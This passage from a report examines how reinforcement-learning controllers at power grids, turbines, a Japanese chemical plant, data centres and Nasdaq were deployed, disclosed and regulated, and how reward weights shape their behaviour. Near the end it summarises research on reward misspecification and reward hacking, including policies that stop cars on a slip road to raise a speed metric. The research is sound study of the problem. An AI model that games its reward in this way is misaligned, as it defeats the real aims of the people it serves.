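Here Δ is the change in losses, taken as a fraction of the losses before the action. F adds up the squared overloads on the lines, and U adds up (V − 1.07)(V − 0.97) for every bus outside the band. Suppose one bus is at 1.08 and no line is overloaded. U is then 0.01 × 0.11 = 0.0011, and the penalty for leaving the bus where it is comes to about 0.00001. If the controller instead brings the bus back into the band and losses rise by 1 per cent, the reward is −1.5. At that step the printed formula favours leaving the voltage too high. (With voltage in kilovolts, the penalty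 on a 220 kV bus would be about 0.5, and the order would be the same.)

Such a conflict could easily arise, because delivering the same power at a lower voltage takes more current, which usually increases losses. It probably mattered little in those six weeks, because a setting that respects every limit and also cuts losses earns more than 50 points, and the results suggest that one was nearly always available. A regulator would still want to know whether the running code used these constants, and nobody would think to ask without having seen the formula.

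*Perspectives on Soft Actor–Critic (SAC)-Aided Operational Control Strategies for Modern Power Systems* describes the prototype in East China, which had a wider scope. In one case study, the policy could adjust up to 150 generators, each by no more than 5 per cent, to keep five heavily loaded transmission corridors below 90 per cent of their limits. The paper appeared in January 2025, but the snapshots for that study date from January to July 2020, so the publication date is not evidence that the controller was still running in 2025.

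### Gas turbines at Jebel Ali

The clearest case of a learning controller acting directly on the electricity supply is an upgrade to five gas turbines at the Dubai utility's Jebel Ali M power station, which began in November 2017. Mirko Düsel, an executive at the turbine manufacturer Siemens Energy, describes the project in Power Progress' *Utilizing reinforcement learning tools for real-time optimization of aging gas turbines*.

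The new controller has two modules. The first uses a digital twin, a physics-based simulation that runs alongside the machine, to estimate the temperature of the gas entering the turbine, because the gas is too hot for a sensor to measure. It uses the estimate to recover power that the turbine has lost with age. The second module contains the policy trained by RL and adjusts combustion to limit emissions and keep the flame stable, which are conflicting aims. Düsel writes that with ordinary RL, a turbine would have had to run for about 100 years to supply enough data, so the company developed a method that needs less data.

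Düsel reports up to 3.5 megawatts more output per turbine and up to 10 per cent lower emissions of nitrogen oxides. Both figures are best results, not averages. Düsel attributes the extra power mainly to the digital twin, so only the emissions figure is evidence of how well the learned policy performs. Düsel does not give the weights that the reward places on emissions and stability. A regulator might have a view on those weights, because people living near the station breathe the emissions, while the utility bears the cost of unstable combustion.

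### The distillation column at Yokkaichi

The chemical plant at Yokkaichi in Japan is better documented publicly. One of its distillation columns purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Rain or snow could upset this balance, and the plant's conventional automatic controls had not been able to maintain it.

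The control-system supplier Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed an RL algorithm called Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming. Yokogawa (2022) describes how the company and the plant's owner at the time, JSR, put it into use. They built a simulator from the plant's design information and trained the policy on it. They then compared the policy's behaviour with past and live plant data and checked whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. For six months, operators reviewed the policy's recommendations and manually entered the accepted ones in the control system. The policy then controlled the valves directly for 35 days (840 hours), from 17 January to 21 February 2022. The existing alarms and interlocks, which block dangerous operations, stayed active.

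The plant passed to ENEOS Materials that April, and Yokogawa (2023) announced in March 2023 that the new owner had formally adopted the controller after almost a year of testing. The announcement reports that steam use and carbon dioxide emissions were 40 per cent lower than under manual control. According to a footnote, the baseline is only the steam that operators previously used to maintain the liquid level, not all the steam that the plant consumes. The companies do not give the tonnage or the period of manual operation used for the comparison.

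The controller was still in service in 2026. *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, Control Global coverage sponsored by Yokogawa, reports that ENEOS manager Yoshiro Sakura told Yokogawa's user conference the controller had run for more than four years without model-related problems. Rule-based limits constrain its actions, and operators can switch it off and return to conventional control. Sakura also said that nobody had taken over manually during the 35-day test.

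In Yokogawa's undated case study *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff add that operators called a colleague's mobile phone several times during the test to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. A count of takeovers would not include those calls. The operators had the means to override the controller but evidently doubted whether the decision was theirs. Such doubt can leave an operator in the position Elish describes, with formal control but little real authority.

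The two Yokogawa accounts also differ about model versions. Yokogawa stressed in its 2023 announcement that the same model could stay in use after the plant's maintenance shutdown. According to the case study, a new and more stable version began operating in April 2022, after that shutdown. Both could be true if the old model would still have worked but the engineers replaced it anyway. If so, the 35-day and year-long results came from different policies. Someone with access to the plant's records may be able to settle the question, since the test equipment included data-logging software, but an outsider cannot.

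Responsibility is clearer here than in most accounts of deployed controllers. In the 2022 project, JSR assessed safety and validity, while Yokogawa built and maintained the AI system. The published list of roles does not include who would answer for an accident. The companies have also not released the reward, although in the 2023 announcement Takamitsu Matsubara, a professor at the Nara institute, calls its design the key to RL.

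Japan's economy ministry subsidised the project, but the subsidy does not show that the ministry inspected it. The two managers who arranged the trial, one from each company, had served together on the committee that drafted the ministry's guidelines on the reliability of AI in plant safety. They knew the official criteria well, but they were judging their own project by criteria they had helped to write. The only outside firm in the 2023 announcement, IoT Analytics, searched public sources to support the claim of a world first but did not audit the steam savings.

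### Cooling for data centres and buildings

Google's system began in 2016 by recommending actions to data-centre staff. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, report that it had since taken direct control of cooling at several sites. Operators had found that carrying out its recommendations by hand took too much effort. Every five minutes, neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. The system discards actions about which its predictions are uncertain and picks the combination with the lowest predicted energy use among those that satisfy its safety constraints. Staff can take their site out of AI control at any time, and the local control system checks every instruction against its own limits before carrying it out.

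Cooling was 12 per cent more efficient than the historical baseline when direct control began and about 30 per cent more efficient nine months later. This comparison cannot fully separate the controller's effect from changes in weather, equipment or computing load. Eight years later, Data Centre Magazine (2026) credited Google's system with a 40 per cent cut in cooling energy and described it as RL deployed across the global fleet since 2016, although in 2016 it only made recommendations.

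Gamble and Gao do not call the Google system RL. The best evidence that it is RL comes from Luo, Paduraru and colleagues at Google, its AI laboratory DeepMind and the building-controls company Trane. Their 2022 paper, *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, describes its own RL algorithm as similar to the one in Google's data centres. It seems reasonable to include the Google system, because a system that estimates the long-run value of its actions from operating data and then picks the best one fits the definition of a learning controller.

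Luo and colleagues tested their algorithm on the cooling plant of a university campus and on a commercial building with shops, flats and a clinic. They alternated days between the learned policy and Trane's existing rules to make the comparison fair. The policy used about 9 per cent less energy at one site and 13 per cent less at the other. These savings are well below Google's 30 per cent, perhaps because the buildings differed and the comparison was stricter. They are closer to the low double-digit savings that the review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) attributes to early RL work on cooling.

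The reward in these tests was minus the energy used in each five-minute step. Occupants' comfort and equipment safety were instead covered by 24 constraints on quantities that the controller observes. The team first considered penalising each violation in the reward but found specific penalty values very hard to get. It therefore trained the networks to predict violations and discard the actions that would cause them, with manual adjustments where the predictions fell short. Disclosure for a controller of this kind has to include the constraints and their thresholds, because the reward alone would reveal almost nothing about how the designers weighed a hot clinic against a higher electricity bill.

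Two other features would complicate an investigation. The team retrained the model every day on all the data collected so far, so each policy lasted only a day. The controller also sometimes chose an action partly because its effect was uncertain, to collect more informative data. If the clinic overheated after such an action, the investigator would need a record showing that the controller had been experimenting.

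### Why grids have moved more slowly

According to recent research, few learning controllers operate real grids. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) attributes the limited deployment to strict safety requirements, policies that break down under rare disturbances, and poor performance on grids unlike those in training. *RL2Grid*, co-written by staff of European grid operators, had reported similar difficulties a year earlier. Researchers who propose a new method or benchmark have some incentive to describe the problem as unsolved, but grid operators have less.

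The Dubai turbines do not contradict this, because their controller tunes combustion inside individual machines with a fixed design, whereas a grid controller faces a network whose layout changes with every outage. Even inside power stations, direct AI control is far from standard. *What Is AI‑Assisted Operation in Power Plants?*, from the control-system supplier Emerson, describes the company's AI as decision support that does not control the process directly. Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, reports that the US energy department's Genesis Mission is funding AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time. This funding may indicate where grid control is heading, but the tools need not use RL, and funding them does not mean they are in service as controllers.

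The table compares the six systems. The three electricity systems are critical infrastructure. Only some governments classify chemical production and data centres that way. The United States counts the chemical sector as critical, and Britain added data centres to its list in 2024. The table lists those cases, along with the campus and the commercial building, as comparable industrial ones.

| System | Type | Authority to act | Fallback | Retraining | Reward public? | Who reported results | Outside check |
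|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiangsu prototype | Critical | Probably advice; pilot of direct control under way in 2020 | Supervisor verifies suggestions | Twice a week | Yes | Developers and grid company | None reported |
| East China prototype | Critical | Proposes actions on top of existing automatic control, after a power-flow check | Existing automatic control | Daily updates recommended | Yes | University researchers and a grid company employee | None reported |
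| Jebel Ali turbines | Critical | Acts directly | Not described | Not described | No | Manufacturer | None reported |
| Yokkaichi column | Comparable | Acts directly since 2022 | Operator can return to conventional control; interlocks stay active | Occasional new versions | No | Supplier and plant owner | None reported for the savings |
| Google data centres | Comparable | Acts directly (reported 2018) | On-site rules; automatic switch-over; operator exit | Improves with new data; schedule not stated | Aim only | Google and DeepMind | None reported |
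| Campus and commercial building | Comparable | Acted directly during tests | Trane's existing rules | Daily | Yes | DeepMind, Google and Trane | None reported |

These six systems do not show how common learning controllers are in water, telecoms or road traffic, and companies have no general duty to announce that they use one. The researchers published their reward formulas, while the companies with controllers in routine service did not. This is consistent with the concern about undisclosed reward design, but six cases are too few to measure how common non-disclosure is. A company might also give an unpublished formula to a regulator who asked for it.

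### What company reports can show

An announcement by two named companies is fairly good evidence of a controller's existence, its start date and whether it controls equipment directly or only advises operators. If Yokogawa had made up the Yokkaichi controller, ENEOS staff would know, and Yokogawa's other customers would soon find out. Announcements are weaker evidence of performance, because the company chooses the baseline, the period and the figure to report. Yokogawa also had a product to sell, having launched a commercial service based on autonomous control AI on 27 February 2023, a month before it announced the adoption at Yokkaichi. The public is also more likely to hear about successful projects, because companies seldom issue a press release when they abandon a pilot.

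None of the reports on these six systems describes a serious failure. To see how little that proves, take Sakura's statement about Yokkaichi at face value and suppose that problems occur at random, at an average rate of λ a year. The probability of none in four years is

$$P(\text{no problems}) = e^{-4\lambda}$$

This falls below 5 per cent only when λ is above about 0.75. Four years without a failure are therefore good evidence against a controller that fails more than about once every 16 months. But they are hardly any help in distinguishing a controller that will fail once in 20 years from one that will fail once in 200, a difference that matters a great deal in a plant full of flammable gas.

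The calculation also depends on outsiders hearing about a problem. If companies publicised only one in ten of their controllers' failures, outsiders would hear nothing about the other nine, so silence would reduce the odds of a hidden failure by only a tenth. Counts of overrides, blocked actions and calls from worried operators would be much more informative, because near misses are more frequent than accidents. Companies rarely volunteer such figures, so the figures are most likely to come out where a regulator can demand them, as the US securities regulator could when Nasdaq wanted to use a learning controller.

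## How the US regulator approved a learning controller at Nasdaq

Nasdaq needed approval from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to use such a controller, because a US stock exchange has to file changes to its rules with the SEC, which invites comments and can refuse. In December 2022 Nasdaq asked to let a policy trained by RL set a waiting time that was fixed in its rulebook. The SEC approved the change on 7 September 2023. Its decision, *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC; Notice of Filing of Amendment* (2023), sets out what Nasdaq disclosed, what outsiders objected to and how the SEC responded.

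### An order that has to wait

The controller serves the Midpoint Extended Life Order, or M-ELO. If the best price anyone in the US markets will pay for a share is $10.00 and the best price at which anyone will sell is $10.02, M-ELOs trade at the midpoint, $10.01. They are hidden from other traders and trade only with each other, though a variant can also trade with certain other hidden midpoint orders whose owners have opted in. Nasdaq designed M-ELOs for investors with long horizons, such as large institutions, who care less about speed.

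An M-ELO must also wait before it can trade. If the price is about to fall to $9.99, a faster trader who sees this will want to sell to a slow institution at the old midpoint. A short wait gives the price time to move first, but an order that waits too long misses good trades. Nasdaq set the wait at half a second in 2018 and cut it to 10 milliseconds in 2020, after customers said the longer wait made them miss opportunities.

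Nasdaq judges the result by the fill rate, which is the share of an order that trades, and the mark-out, which is the movement in price after a trade. A large mark-out suggests that somebody traded just before the market turned against them. Shorter waits tend to raise the fill rate, while longer ones protect against bad mark-outs when prices are volatile.

### The controller and its reward

Every 30 seconds, the policy either leaves a stock's wait unchanged or lengthens or shortens it by 0.25 or 0.5 milliseconds. It makes about 780 of these decisions per stock over a trading day of six and a half hours. The wait starts the day at 1.25 milliseconds and must stay between 0.25 and 2.5, so it has only ten possible values. Nasdaq's developers thought that updating the wait with every incoming order would be ideal but too difficult at the exchange's speed.

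The observation consists of 142 data points drawn from public market data and Nasdaq's records of M-ELO activity. A wider spread between buying and selling prices, more variable prices and more firms placing sell orders tend to lengthen the wait. Larger trades and more unfilled buy orders tend to shorten it.

The reward combines the two measures, so the policy scored well in training if it achieved a higher fill rate or lower mark-outs than a simulation of the existing 10-millisecond wait. The developers chose this blend after also building versions that favoured one measure over the other. They trained the policy on a simulated order book, using data from the first quarter of 2022 for 380 (6 per cent) of the 6,257 stocks in which M-ELOs traded. Those 380 stocks made up about 67 per cent of M-ELO volume and included some thinly traded ones.

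In simulation, the fill rate rose by 20.3 per cent and mark-outs fell by 11.4 per cent. Nasdaq added the two figures and reported a combined improvement of 31.7 per cent. Adding them gives a 1 per cent gain in fill rate the same weight as a 1 per cent cut in mark-outs, although an investor might value them differently.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from learning. Even the longest wait the policy can choose in normal conditions is a quarter of the old one. Leuchtkafer, the most persistent outside commenter on the proposal, later pointed to a benchmark in Nasdaq's technical paper in which a timer set at random raised the simulated fill rate by roughly 22 per cent. If that result holds, shortening the wait was enough to explain the higher fill rate, and the case for a learned policy rests mainly on mark-outs.

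A fixed rule overrides the policy when a stock becomes unstable. Each time the best buying or selling price changes, the software measures how far the midpoint between them has ranged over the previous three seconds and compares that range with a threshold. The threshold is set so that about 1 per cent of the previous trading day would have counted as unstable. If the threshold is 3 cents and the midpoint has ranged from $10.00 to $10.05, the wait rises to 12 milliseconds for at least 750 milliseconds. The same 12-millisecond wait applies when trading resumes after a halt, or if the policy's signal fails to arrive. The rule is a runtime shield with a sensible fallback, and it does not depend on the neural network being reliable.

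### The terms of approval

The rule names the two goals, and the technical paper attached to the public filing gives equations for the fill rate, the mark-out and the score that the policy receives in training. This is much more than the companies running controllers at Yokkaichi or Jebel Ali have published. However, the SEC decision describes only in words how the two goals are combined, and doesn't give their relative weight or the discount factor.

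Nasdaq must get the SEC's approval before it changes the list of data points, the range of waits, the size or frequency of the adjustments, or the rules for unstable markets. It does not need approval when retraining changes the weight the policy gives each data point. The SEC reasoned that the approved rule already implies these changes in weight, because it states the goals they must serve.

This division is practical because the original approval took more than eight months, and no exchange could seek a new one every week. But the weights determine almost everything the policy does within its range. A version that nearly always chose 0.25 milliseconds would have the same approved structure as one that nearly always chose 2.5 milliseconds.

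Nasdaq retrains the policy weekly, outside market hours, starting from the existing version instead of from scratch. It puts the new version into service only if Nasdaq expects better results on the two goals. The policy is fixed between retrainings, so the same inputs lead to the same decision throughout the week. Nasdaq compares the versions itself, and when one measure improves while the other gets worse, the outcome depends on the weight each has in the blend.

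Nasdaq must keep a copy of each version of the model and give it to the SEC on request. Separate rules require it to report the material terms of every order, and each significant event in the order's life, to the Consolidated Audit Trail, a central record of US securities trading. Together these should let an investigator establish which policy was running when a disputed trade took place and rerun it, though the investigator would have to reconstruct the 142 inputs for that moment. Nasdaq undertook to keep copies of the models but did not mention the training data, the simulator or the rejected versions, which would all help explain why a policy behaved as it did.

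Nasdaq must alert traders before it introduces a retrained version that it expects to shift fill rates or mark-outs by 10 per cent or more in either direction. This requirement depends on a forecast, so a version that does unexpectedly badly in live trading does not trigger an alert. Gradual change may not trigger one either. If four successive versions each lowered the fill rate by 9 per cent in exchange for better mark-outs, none would require an alert, but together they would cut the fill rate by 31 per cent. Traders would have to notice the trend in the monthly statistics that Nasdaq also promised to publish, which include how often the wait changes.

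Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity (Regulation SCI), which the SEC adopted in 2014, covers the technology of exchanges and other important market institutions. These institutions must have policies designed to keep their systems working and compliant with the law, notify the SEC of significant failures, and review their systems every year. Nasdaq acknowledged that these duties apply to developing and retraining the model as well as to the software that runs during the day. This matters because many mistakes in a learning controller begin in training. Nasdaq built the controller itself and remains responsible for its compliance, including for those mistakes.

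Nasdaq offered some of this only later. When the SEC opened formal proceedings in April 2023, it listed what Nasdaq had added after the first comments: the full list of data points, a description of retraining, the changes that would need approval and a promise of regular statistics. Nasdaq added the acknowledgement about Regulation SCI and the results of a test for bias in a further amendment in July. According to the SEC's public comment file, only two outsiders had written in by the time of the approval, Leuchtkafer and Joseph Saluzzi of the brokerage Themis Trading. The process worked, but it relied on a couple of people being willing to read a technical paper.

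### Does a policy that changes every week exercise discretion?

Leuchtkafer's main objection was legal. US rules define an exchange partly by its use of "established, non-discretionary methods" to bring buyers and sellers together. A broker can use judgement about when and how to trade a customer's order, but an exchange is supposed to apply the same published rules to everyone.

Leuchtkafer argued that the new M-ELO lets Nasdaq exercise judgement over customers' orders, even if software applies it. The same order, arriving in the same market conditions, could wait longer or shorter in August than in May because the policy had been retrained in between. Nasdaq also chooses the data, writes the goals, designs the learning process and controls the possible actions, and the result determines when a customer's order can trade. Both commenters compared the proposal unfavourably with IEX, a rival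 exchange that publishes the formula it uses to detect an unstable price, so that traders can reproduce the result.

Nasdaq replied that the policy pursues published goals through a mathematical procedure from which it cannot deviate. It added that exchanges already use random timers to settle ties between orders without anyone considering them brokers, and that they do not have to publish the source code for their other complicated order types.

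The SEC sided with Nasdaq. It held that methods fixed before the trading day begins count as established, even if they produce different waits for different orders, and that IEX's level of detail did not set the standard for other exchanges. But it conceded that the model's full details are "not readily intelligible" and that neither Nasdaq nor traders could easily predict the exact wait for a given stock at a given time.

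The SEC has the better argument on individual orders, because nobody at Nasdaq can look at a customer's order and decide to hold it back for an extra millisecond. Leuchtkafer's demand that an exchange's methods never vary would also rule out the random timers already in use. Even a conventional exchange can change its rules between May and August.

The objection is stronger when it concerns the people who produce the policy. Nasdaq's staff select the data for retraining and judge whether a new version is good enough to use. These decisions do not go through the SEC, although an ordinary rule change of similar importance would. The SEC's test is also easy to pass, because it requires only that the program be fixed before the opening bell, and almost any program meets that requirement if nobody alters it during the day. Even a table of waits drawn at random every Sunday would pass. The approved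 controller differs from such a table in its stated goals, and the narrow range of waits limits the harm it can do.

Whether the policy is legally classed as discretionary matters less for accountability than it might seem from the dispute. Officials and doctors exercise discretion and are routinely held to account for it. Even if the policy is classed as non-discretionary, someone still needs to ask Nasdaq why it deployed a particular version.

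### The test for bias

The law also forbids exchange rules designed to discriminate unfairly between customers. Nasdaq compared simulated results under the fixed and learned waits for the firms behind more than 95 per cent of M-ELO activity in the first quarter of 2022. It reported that every firm's results improved to some extent on both measures under the learned waits, and that no firm or type of firm gained disproportionately.

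Leuchtkafer asked why Nasdaq had left out the remaining 5 per cent and how it had defined activity. A firm that places few but very large orders might count as inactive by one measure and important by another. Nasdaq then analysed the excluded firms. Their results varied more, but in simulation each firm's fill rate stayed the same or improved. According to the SEC's summary, this second analysis covered fill rates but not mark-outs. Nasdaq's only letter after the objection is dated 6 September 2023, the day before the approval, so nobody had a real opportunity to reply.

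The SEC found the evidence sufficient. Most companies publish less evidence about a learning controller, but this evidence had limits beyond the ones Leuchtkafer raised. The test used data from the same quarter as the training data. It also examined the original model, although customers would trade under versions retrained every week. Nasdaq promised to repeat the review "periodically" but did not commit to a schedule.

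When a price rises after a trade, the buyer gains exactly what the seller loses, so mark-outs can improve for both only in the sense that the price moves less in either direction. Nasdaq's reference to "the absolute values of mark-outs" suggests that it meant this when it said every firm's mark-outs improved. A test of absolute values could miss a policy that reduced price movements overall but left one group of firms more often on the losing side.

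Nasdaq's argument about manipulation is weaker for stocks with few M-ELO users. It told the SEC that the waits depend on conditions across the market and not on what M-ELO users do in a particular stock, but the data points include the number of firms placing M-ELO sell orders and the number of M-ELO buy orders still waiting. In a stock with only two or three M-ELO users, one firm could influence those figures. The SEC concluded that manipulating such a complex model would probably cost more than it earned, which is plausible when the gain is only a millisecond or two.

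### After the launch

Nasdaq rolled out the controller between April and mid-May 2024. Basar (2024) reports in *Nasdaq Finalizes Rollout of AI Order Type* that chief executive Adena Friedman credited it with increasing both volume and fill rates by 20 per cent. Basar describes the controller as the first AI-powered order type to win SEC approval.

However, Leuchtkafer compared Nasdaq's monthly report for March 2024, the last full month of the fixed wait, with the one for May and found that the fill rate had fallen for every order size.

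| Order size (shares) | Fill rate, March 2024 (%) | Fill rate, May 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 86.0 | 80.0 |
| 101–250 | 70.6 | 65.3 |
| 251–500 | 62.6 | 59.5 |
| 501–1,000 | 51.2 | 47.1 |
| 1,001–2,000 | 41.3 | 36.5 |
| 2,001–5,000 | 26.3 | 24.5 |
| More than 5,000 | 10.9 | 10.3 |

Mark-outs improved for the smallest of the eight trade-size groups, stayed the same for one and got slightly worse for the other six. The reports probably use basis points (hundredths of a per cent), in which case each of those six declines amounted to between 10 and 20 cents on a trade of $10,000.

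Both accounts could be true. Small orders fill much more often than large ones, so the overall rate can rise while the rate for every size falls, if customers switch to smaller orders. For the 1–100 and 2,001–5,000 groups alone, an increase in the smaller orders' share from 40 to 65 per cent would have raised the combined fill rate from about 50 to 61 per cent, an improvement of a fifth. That would be a very large shift in two months, however, and the higher fill rate would not be evidence that the controller worked well. Friedman may also have been comparing different periods.

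Two months are not enough to prove that the controller made things worse. The rollout was still under way in early May, and new customers may have brought orders that are harder to fill. Volatility is not an obvious explanation, since it was similar across the market in March and May. A fairer trial would have run the fixed and learned waits in parallel, or on alternate days as in the cooling tests. The staggered rollout also gave Nasdaq a chance to compare stocks that had switched with similar stocks that had not. Still, the early figures do not support the claim that a 20 per cent gain in simulation carried over to the real market.

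The launch also raised questions about whether Nasdaq was following the terms of approval. In a revised notice, Nasdaq told traders that between 15 and 31 May, stocks that were newly listed or had a corporate action, such as a share split, might revert to the old 10-millisecond wait. The approved rule allowed waits of 0.25 to 2.5 milliseconds, or 12 in the special cases, but not 10. Leuchtkafer found no rule that permitted the exception and no request for approval. Leuchtkafer also wrote that the May report lacked the promised figures on how often the wait changes.

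A temporary return to a longer, familiar wait probably did investors little harm, and Nasdaq may have had a legal basis that it did not publish. But the fixed limits were central to the SEC's finding that the controller protects investors. If Nasdaq can depart from them by issuing a notice, they are weaker than the SEC assumed when it approved the controller.

The SEC's comment file lists seven letters from Leuchtkafer between June 2024 and January 2025, but none from Nasdaq after September 2023. Before the approval, Nasdaq responded to criticism in the file with detailed replies and several new commitments, but later criticism received no public answer. Nasdaq had no duty to answer comments on a rule already in force, and the SEC may have raised the matter privately, since SEC examinations of exchanges are confidential.

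Accountability, in Bovens's sense, comes after the fact, so the months of questioning in 2023 were closer to licensing. They created the means of holding Nasdaq to account later, including the archive of models, but the public file doesn't show whether the SEC has ever asked to see an archived model. It also doesn't show whether the controller is still running in 2026, because its last entry dates from January 2025. The approval has no expiry date, so Nasdaq would not need to renew it, but a permanent return to a fixed wait would normally require a new filing.

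### How far the case transfers

This controller was unusually easy to approve partly because using it is voluntary, whereas households cannot choose the voltage they receive. Nasdaq's customers lost the option of the old M-ELO, but they can choose another type of order or another exchange.

M-ELO trades also make up a small part of the US stock market, averaging about $625 million a day in July 2023, or 0.12 per cent of the value traded. The SEC relied on that share when it judged that manipulation would not be worth the effort. A regulator could not rely on small scale in the same way when assessing a controller that sets voltages for a whole city.

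The most important difference is that Nasdaq's controller sets a single number with tight limits. Whatever goes wrong in the neural network, an M-ELO waits no longer than 2.5 milliseconds in normal conditions, and anyone can check this without understanding the model. A voltage controller sets several devices at once, and the resulting voltage can be outside its limit even when every set point is within its own, as in the Wednesday example. A grid regulator that borrowed the SEC's approach would therefore need to limit the results of an action as well as the action itself.

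Weekly retraining is also harder to transfer to a power grid. Nasdaq collects data on thousands of stocks every trading day, so it should quickly notice if a new version performs badly in ordinary conditions. A grid company may wait years to see a particular combination of outages and weather, so a new version's success against the previous one on last week's snapshots is much weaker evidence of how it will perform.

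Other terms would work almost anywhere, because they don't depend on the speed of a stock exchange or the size of the market. A grid company could keep every version of its policy, disclose the policy's goals to its regulator and agree in advance which changes need permission. Nasdaq accepted these terms because the law required it to seek approval first and the regulator could refuse.

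## Experiments on reward design for grids and other physical systems

Nasdaq told the SEC which two goals its reward combined, but the published decision does not give their relative weight. A small example from a power grid shows how much can depend on such a number. Suppose a voltage controller has a choice of two actions. Action A loses 40 megawatts (MW) as heat in the lines and keeps every bus within its voltage band. Action B loses only 34 MW but leaves one bus outside the band. The reward is minus the losses, minus a penalty p for each violation:

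$$R_A = -40 \qquad\qquad R_B = -34 - p$$

B scores higher whenever the penalty p is below 6. A well-trained controller therefore leaves the bus outside its voltage band to save 6 MW when p is 5, but not when p is 7. Whoever set p decided how many megawatts of savings justify a violation. If each step lasts five minutes, saving 6 MW saves half a megawatt-hour, worth $30 at a wholesale price of $60 per megawatt-hour. All the grid's customers share that saving, while the people connected near the bus get the wrong voltage.

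An investigator could not recover p from a log of actions alone. If the controller chose B, p may have been below 6, the policy may have been badly trained, or the simulator may have wrongly placed the bus inside the band. If it chose A, p could have been 7 or 7,000. A long series of decisions would narrow the range, but only if the investigator knew the form of the reward and the alternatives available at each decision.

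Some rewards explicitly rank customers. *Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization for Power Distribution System Restoration* (2025) describes controllers that reconnect customers after an outage, using at most 2,400 kilowatts of generation. The reward multiplies the power restored to each load by that load's weight, then subtracts terms for line losses and broken limits. If a hospital had a weight of 3 and a housing estate a weight of 1, restoring 100 kilowatts to the hospital would earn as much as restoring 300 kilowatts to the homes. The weights serve as a priority list, which a utility might otherwise have to defend in public.

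### Rewards that miss their aim

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, made an early systematic study of what happens when the reward differs from the real aim. They used four simulators, covering road traffic, epidemic response, insulin dosing and a video game. For each, they defined a "true" reward, then trained policies on deliberately faulty substitutes, nine in all. They also varied the size of the neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000 to see whether more capable policies did better or worse.

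In one traffic test, cars joined a motorway from a slip road. The aim was to shorten journeys, but the controllers were rewarded instead for the average speed of the traffic. Small neural networks let the cars they controlled merge, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger networks stopped the cars they controlled on the slip road. This raised the average speed because the more numerous cars on the motorway no longer had to brake, but the stopped cars could not continue their journeys.

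In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the policies became more capable, and in four of those five it fell suddenly. A trial with a small network might therefore not show how a larger one will behave. The substitute and true rewards were positively correlated in most cases, so checking the correlation would have reassured a designer.

The type of fault seems to have mattered. Only one of the four rewards with the right aims but the wrong weights led to a bad policy, compared with three of the four that used the wrong measure for an aim or left an aim out. The ninth reward, which measured speed only near the merge, also led to a bad policy. Nine cases are too few to establish a pattern, and because Pan and colleagues built the faults on purpose, the failure rate of five in nine does not show how often engineers make such mistakes.

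Some of the "true" rewards are also debatable, and a reward can be called misspecified only after someone has settled the aim. In the insulin test, the policy learned to reduce a patient's medical risk. The researchers count this as a failure because the treatment cost more, which would matter to a patient who struggles to pay for insulin, but many doctors would call it a success. In the epidemic test, larger networks imposed restrictions early and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. The researchers count this as a failure too, because restrictions without visible illness are politically damaging.

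*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, 2025), a later study, supports the general finding. It covered 15,247 training episodes from 15 environments and five algorithms. Reward hacking, in which a policy scores well by exploiting a flaw in its reward, depended strongly on how closely the reward matched the true aim and on how often it gave feedback. Countermeasures reduced its frequency by up to 54.6 per cent in controlled tests, though Shihab found the trade-offs harder in practice. The environments included video games and simulated robots, and none of the three application studies was about a power system.

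### What the weights do on a grid

In *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning for Secure and Stable Power System Operation*, Papadopoulos, Tsaousoglou and Vorwerk (2026) of the Technical University of Denmark trained a controller both to prevent overloaded lines and to improve the damping of power swings between generators. These swings can follow a disturbance on the grid and should die away quickly. Engineers measure how quickly they do with the damping ratio, which is negative if the swings grow. The paper gives every coefficient of the reward, so an outsider can work out how much each event adds to or subtracts from it.

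| Event in one step | Effect on the reward |
|---|---|
| One line or transformer is overloaded now | −25 |
| One line or transformer would be overloaded if a particular line failed | −0.5 |
| The damping ratio is 5 percentage points higher | +1 |
| The controller moves 50 MW of generation | −1 |
| The controller changes a voltage set point by 0.05 per unit | −1 |
| The power-flow calculation finds no solution | −10,000 |

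In the reward, one present overload counts as much as 50 that would follow a line failure, and a gain of 5 points in damping offsets two of those potential overloads. The researchers adjusted these values by hand until the controller respected the line limits and still responded to the other aims. They did not base the values on an operating rule or a study of costs, and a grid operator might find the resulting trade-offs acceptable or alarming.

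They then trained five controllers with the damping weight and five with it set to zero, changing nothing else. On 500 new sequences of changing demand, both kinds almost eliminated overloads, but only the controllers with a damping weight used voltage set points to steady the grid. With the weight at zero, damping depended mostly on how demand happened to change. A report that listed only overloads would have made the two kinds look equally good.

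Papadopoulos and colleagues motivate the study with the blackout of Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, in which operators' efforts to calm poorly damped oscillations appear to have contributed to a rapid rise in voltage. Yet the study's reward has no term for voltages outside the permitted band. The study relies instead on limits on the generators' set points, the kind of check that was not enough in the Wednesday example. The test grid has only nine buses, and the researchers invented the demand patterns because they had no representative real ones.

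Leaving a harm out of the reward also affects how a controller behaves, because the designer has implicitly given that harm no weight. Shi and colleagues tested this in a simulated 200-bus grid with 17 transformers that wear slightly each time their settings change, adding a bonus to the reward for each transformer left alone. With the bonus at zero, the controller moved all 17 in 2,605 of 10,000 test cases. As the bonus rose, it moved fewer of them and still corrected the voltages.

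### Hard limits as large weights

An engineer may object that some limits should never be broken in exchange for lower losses. In the opening example, p can be chosen to enforce this rule. If total losses on the grid can never exceed 60 MW, every action without a violation scores at least −60, and every action with one scores −p or lower. Any p above 60 therefore ranks every permitted action above every forbidden one.

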